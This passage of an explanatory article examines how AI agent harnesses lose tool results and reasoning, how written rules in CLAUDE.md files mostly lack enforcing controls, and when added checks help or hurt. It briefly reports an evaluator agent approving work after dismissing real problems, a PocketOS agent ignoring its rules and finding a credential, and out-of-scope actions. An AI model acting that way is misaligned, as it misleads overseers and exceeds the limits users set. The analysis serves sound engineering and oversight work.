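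That pattern doesn't prove the cut caused the wrong answers, so Sehgal and colleagues put the defect back into a repaired harness. On faults that started a new program, the agent was right in 15 of 15 runs with the defect and 14 of 15 without it. With the defect, it found the answer by other routes, but its median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68. When the researchers also reversed the order of the data, so that the cut removed the list containing the culprit, the median rose to 76, and the agent was still right every time. On one large recording from a production system, where the agent had no easy alternative, it was right in three of six runs with the repaired harness and none of five with the defect. These runs are too few to show how much the cut reduces accuracy. Two of the seven popular agent frameworks the researchers inspected also cut results by position.

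Harnesses can lose results in other ways. *Harness-Bench* (2026) inspected 237 runs of one model-harness pair. In 38 of them, a compaction notice replaced a tool result before the model had seen it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a case in which two harnesses ran the same model and a command hung in both. One harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported this to the model, which found the problem and solved the task. The other had no default time limit, so the agent waited until the 40-minute deadline and produced nothing.

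Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the best-documented case in a commercial product. On March 26, 2026, the company changed how Claude Code resumed sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The harness was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it cleared that reasoning on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the harness cleared even the reasoning for the current work.

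The agent could still see its actions but fewer and fewer of its reasons for them. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated clearing also prevented the server from reusing earlier calculations, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, so a test that started a fresh session and finished it within an hour would have missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. When the company later gave the faulty change to its automated reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug with the relevant code repositories available, but Opus 4.6 did not.

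### Written rules and controls in code

PocketOS gave its agent written rules, but the agent could ignore them. Many projects depend on such rules, which developers put in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, checked the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files against built-in controls that could enforce them without extra code. Between 84% and 96% of the rules had no match, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule.

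A developer can turn the rule "Never run `npm publish`" into a Claude Code permission rule that denies the command. This doesn't work for "Never put customer secrets in logs", because a permission rule can compare commands and file paths but can't recognize a secret in a log. Rules that depend on circumstances are also difficult to express as permission settings. A developer can block a command completely or require approval every time, but no built-in setting allows it only during a release.

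Yan found no suitable control for 84% to 96% of the rules, but teams may enforce some of them with hooks or automated tests, which the study didn't examine. The study also didn't check whether developers had enabled the controls that existed for the remaining rules, so some of those may go unenforced. The search found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files.

A written rule can still influence an agent. Yan cites an experiment in which removing one sentence about the permitted scope of a task raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. But enforced and unenforced rules look the same in the file, so a developer gets no warning that a rule depends entirely on the model. Yan suggests that agent software should show which rules are enforced by a control and mark the rest as advice.

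### Anthropic's advice for long runs

Anthropic describes a harness with three agents for building applications over several hours. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator operates the program as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree on a contract that lists the criteria for "done". One stage of a project to build a video-game editor had 27 criteria. If the program fails any part of the evaluation, the generator receives detailed feedback and tries again.

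This resembles the two controls that scored highest in the study of failed runs, an independent judge and a task contract. But at first the evaluator would identify a real problem, dismiss it as minor, and approve the program. The engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times. Even then it missed some bugs, but the game it approved was playable, while the one that a single agent built was not. This was one comparison, and the three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run.

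Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* focuses on where to keep state. The company first ran the harness, the agent's workspace and the session log in one container (an isolated software environment), so it lost the session if the container failed. It then separated the three, and now if the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last recorded event. This protects the history, but the log alone can't show whether a payment sent just before the crash went through.

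The same redesign keeps credentials out of the environment where the agent runs code, so an agent searching that environment can't come across a token as the PocketOS agent did. It also cut the median wait for the first response by about 60%, because a session no longer waits for a container it may not need.

Other practitioners recommend similar methods. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) advise developers to use persistent state, testable definitions of completion and critics that try out the software. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani describes a much simpler version, in which each pass starts with an empty context and reads the plan, progress notes and rules from files. Osmani says a developer can build this in an evening with a short script.

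### What added structure costs

*StateM* (2026) argues for more structure. Its harness divides a task into explicit stages, restores the relevant instructions at the start of each, and requires the agent to meet set conditions before moving on. The system scored 95.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, but the score depends on the model as well as the harness.

Studies that try to separate the harness's effect from the model's disagree about how much the harness matters. *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness improved results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 about as much as choosing the best model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three harnesses on 50 tasks. The fortyfold difference in token use mentioned in the first section comes from this study, yet success rates for the same model differed by at most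 8 percentage points. A harness that uses more tokens therefore isn't necessarily more reliable.

Frequent intervention can also ruin good runs. *CHILL-Harness* (2026) compares a harness that learns when to change an agent's plan with a version that runs a full review at every opportunity. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the selective version solved 71.3% of tasks and the one that always ran a full review solved 27.7%. The constant reviews also used 18 million extra tokens and added 38 hours of total delay across the benchmark.

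The timing of a check also matters. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared intervening during a run when the agent seems uncertain with checking the finished answer and retrying if necessary. Checking at the end gave more accurate answers on all three benchmarks for a similar number of steps. This suits questions whose wrong answers can be discarded, but it would come too late to prevent a mistaken deletion or payment.

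Several other studies found no benefit from added structure, or a loss:

- *Harness Evolution, Rethought* tested harnesses that a program had improved automatically. They scored 67.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 68.2 for the original harness and 72.3 for simply making several attempts in parallel.
- In *It's Not the Size* (2026), two small models completed fewer tasks with a minimal harness than with none.
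- *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* found that dividing a task too finely or restricting the agent too much could lower the success rate. Planning only the first steps sometimes worked better.
- Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers and concluded that extra scaffolding doesn't consistently make agents more reliable.

A simple calculation shows why a control can stop being useful as models improve. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share *s* of its runs. A control rescues a share *a* of the runs that would have failed and ruins a share *b* of those that would have succeeded. It raises the success rate only if

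(1 − *s*)*a* > *sb*

Suppose a control rescues 30% of the runs that would otherwise fail. If the agent succeeds half the time without it, the control helps as long as it ruins fewer than 30% of the runs that would have succeeded. That limit falls to 3.3% if the agent already succeeds 90% of the time, and to 0.3% at 99%. A control that helps a weak model can therefore lower a strong model's success rate.

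Anthropic found that some harness controls became unnecessary as its models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when its context was nearly full, so the company's harness periodically started a new agent with an empty context. Opus 4.5 no longer did this, which made the resets unnecessary. With Opus 4.6, the engineer who built the three-agent harness also stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator check it only once, at the end. The evaluator still helped on tasks near the limit of the model's ability but added unnecessary overhead on easier ones.

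The calculation counts every failure equally, so it doesn't justify removing an approval gate that occasionally prevents the loss of a database. Such a gate can be worth having even if the agent completes slightly fewer tasks. It also protects against mistakes too rare to show up in most tests.

Anthropic recommends removing one harness component at a time. The engineer had first cut the harness back drastically, and when performance fell, couldn't tell which parts had mattered. For controls that protect a user's limits, this kind of test has to count forbidden actions as well as finished tasks, and include situations where the agent has a reason to take those actions.
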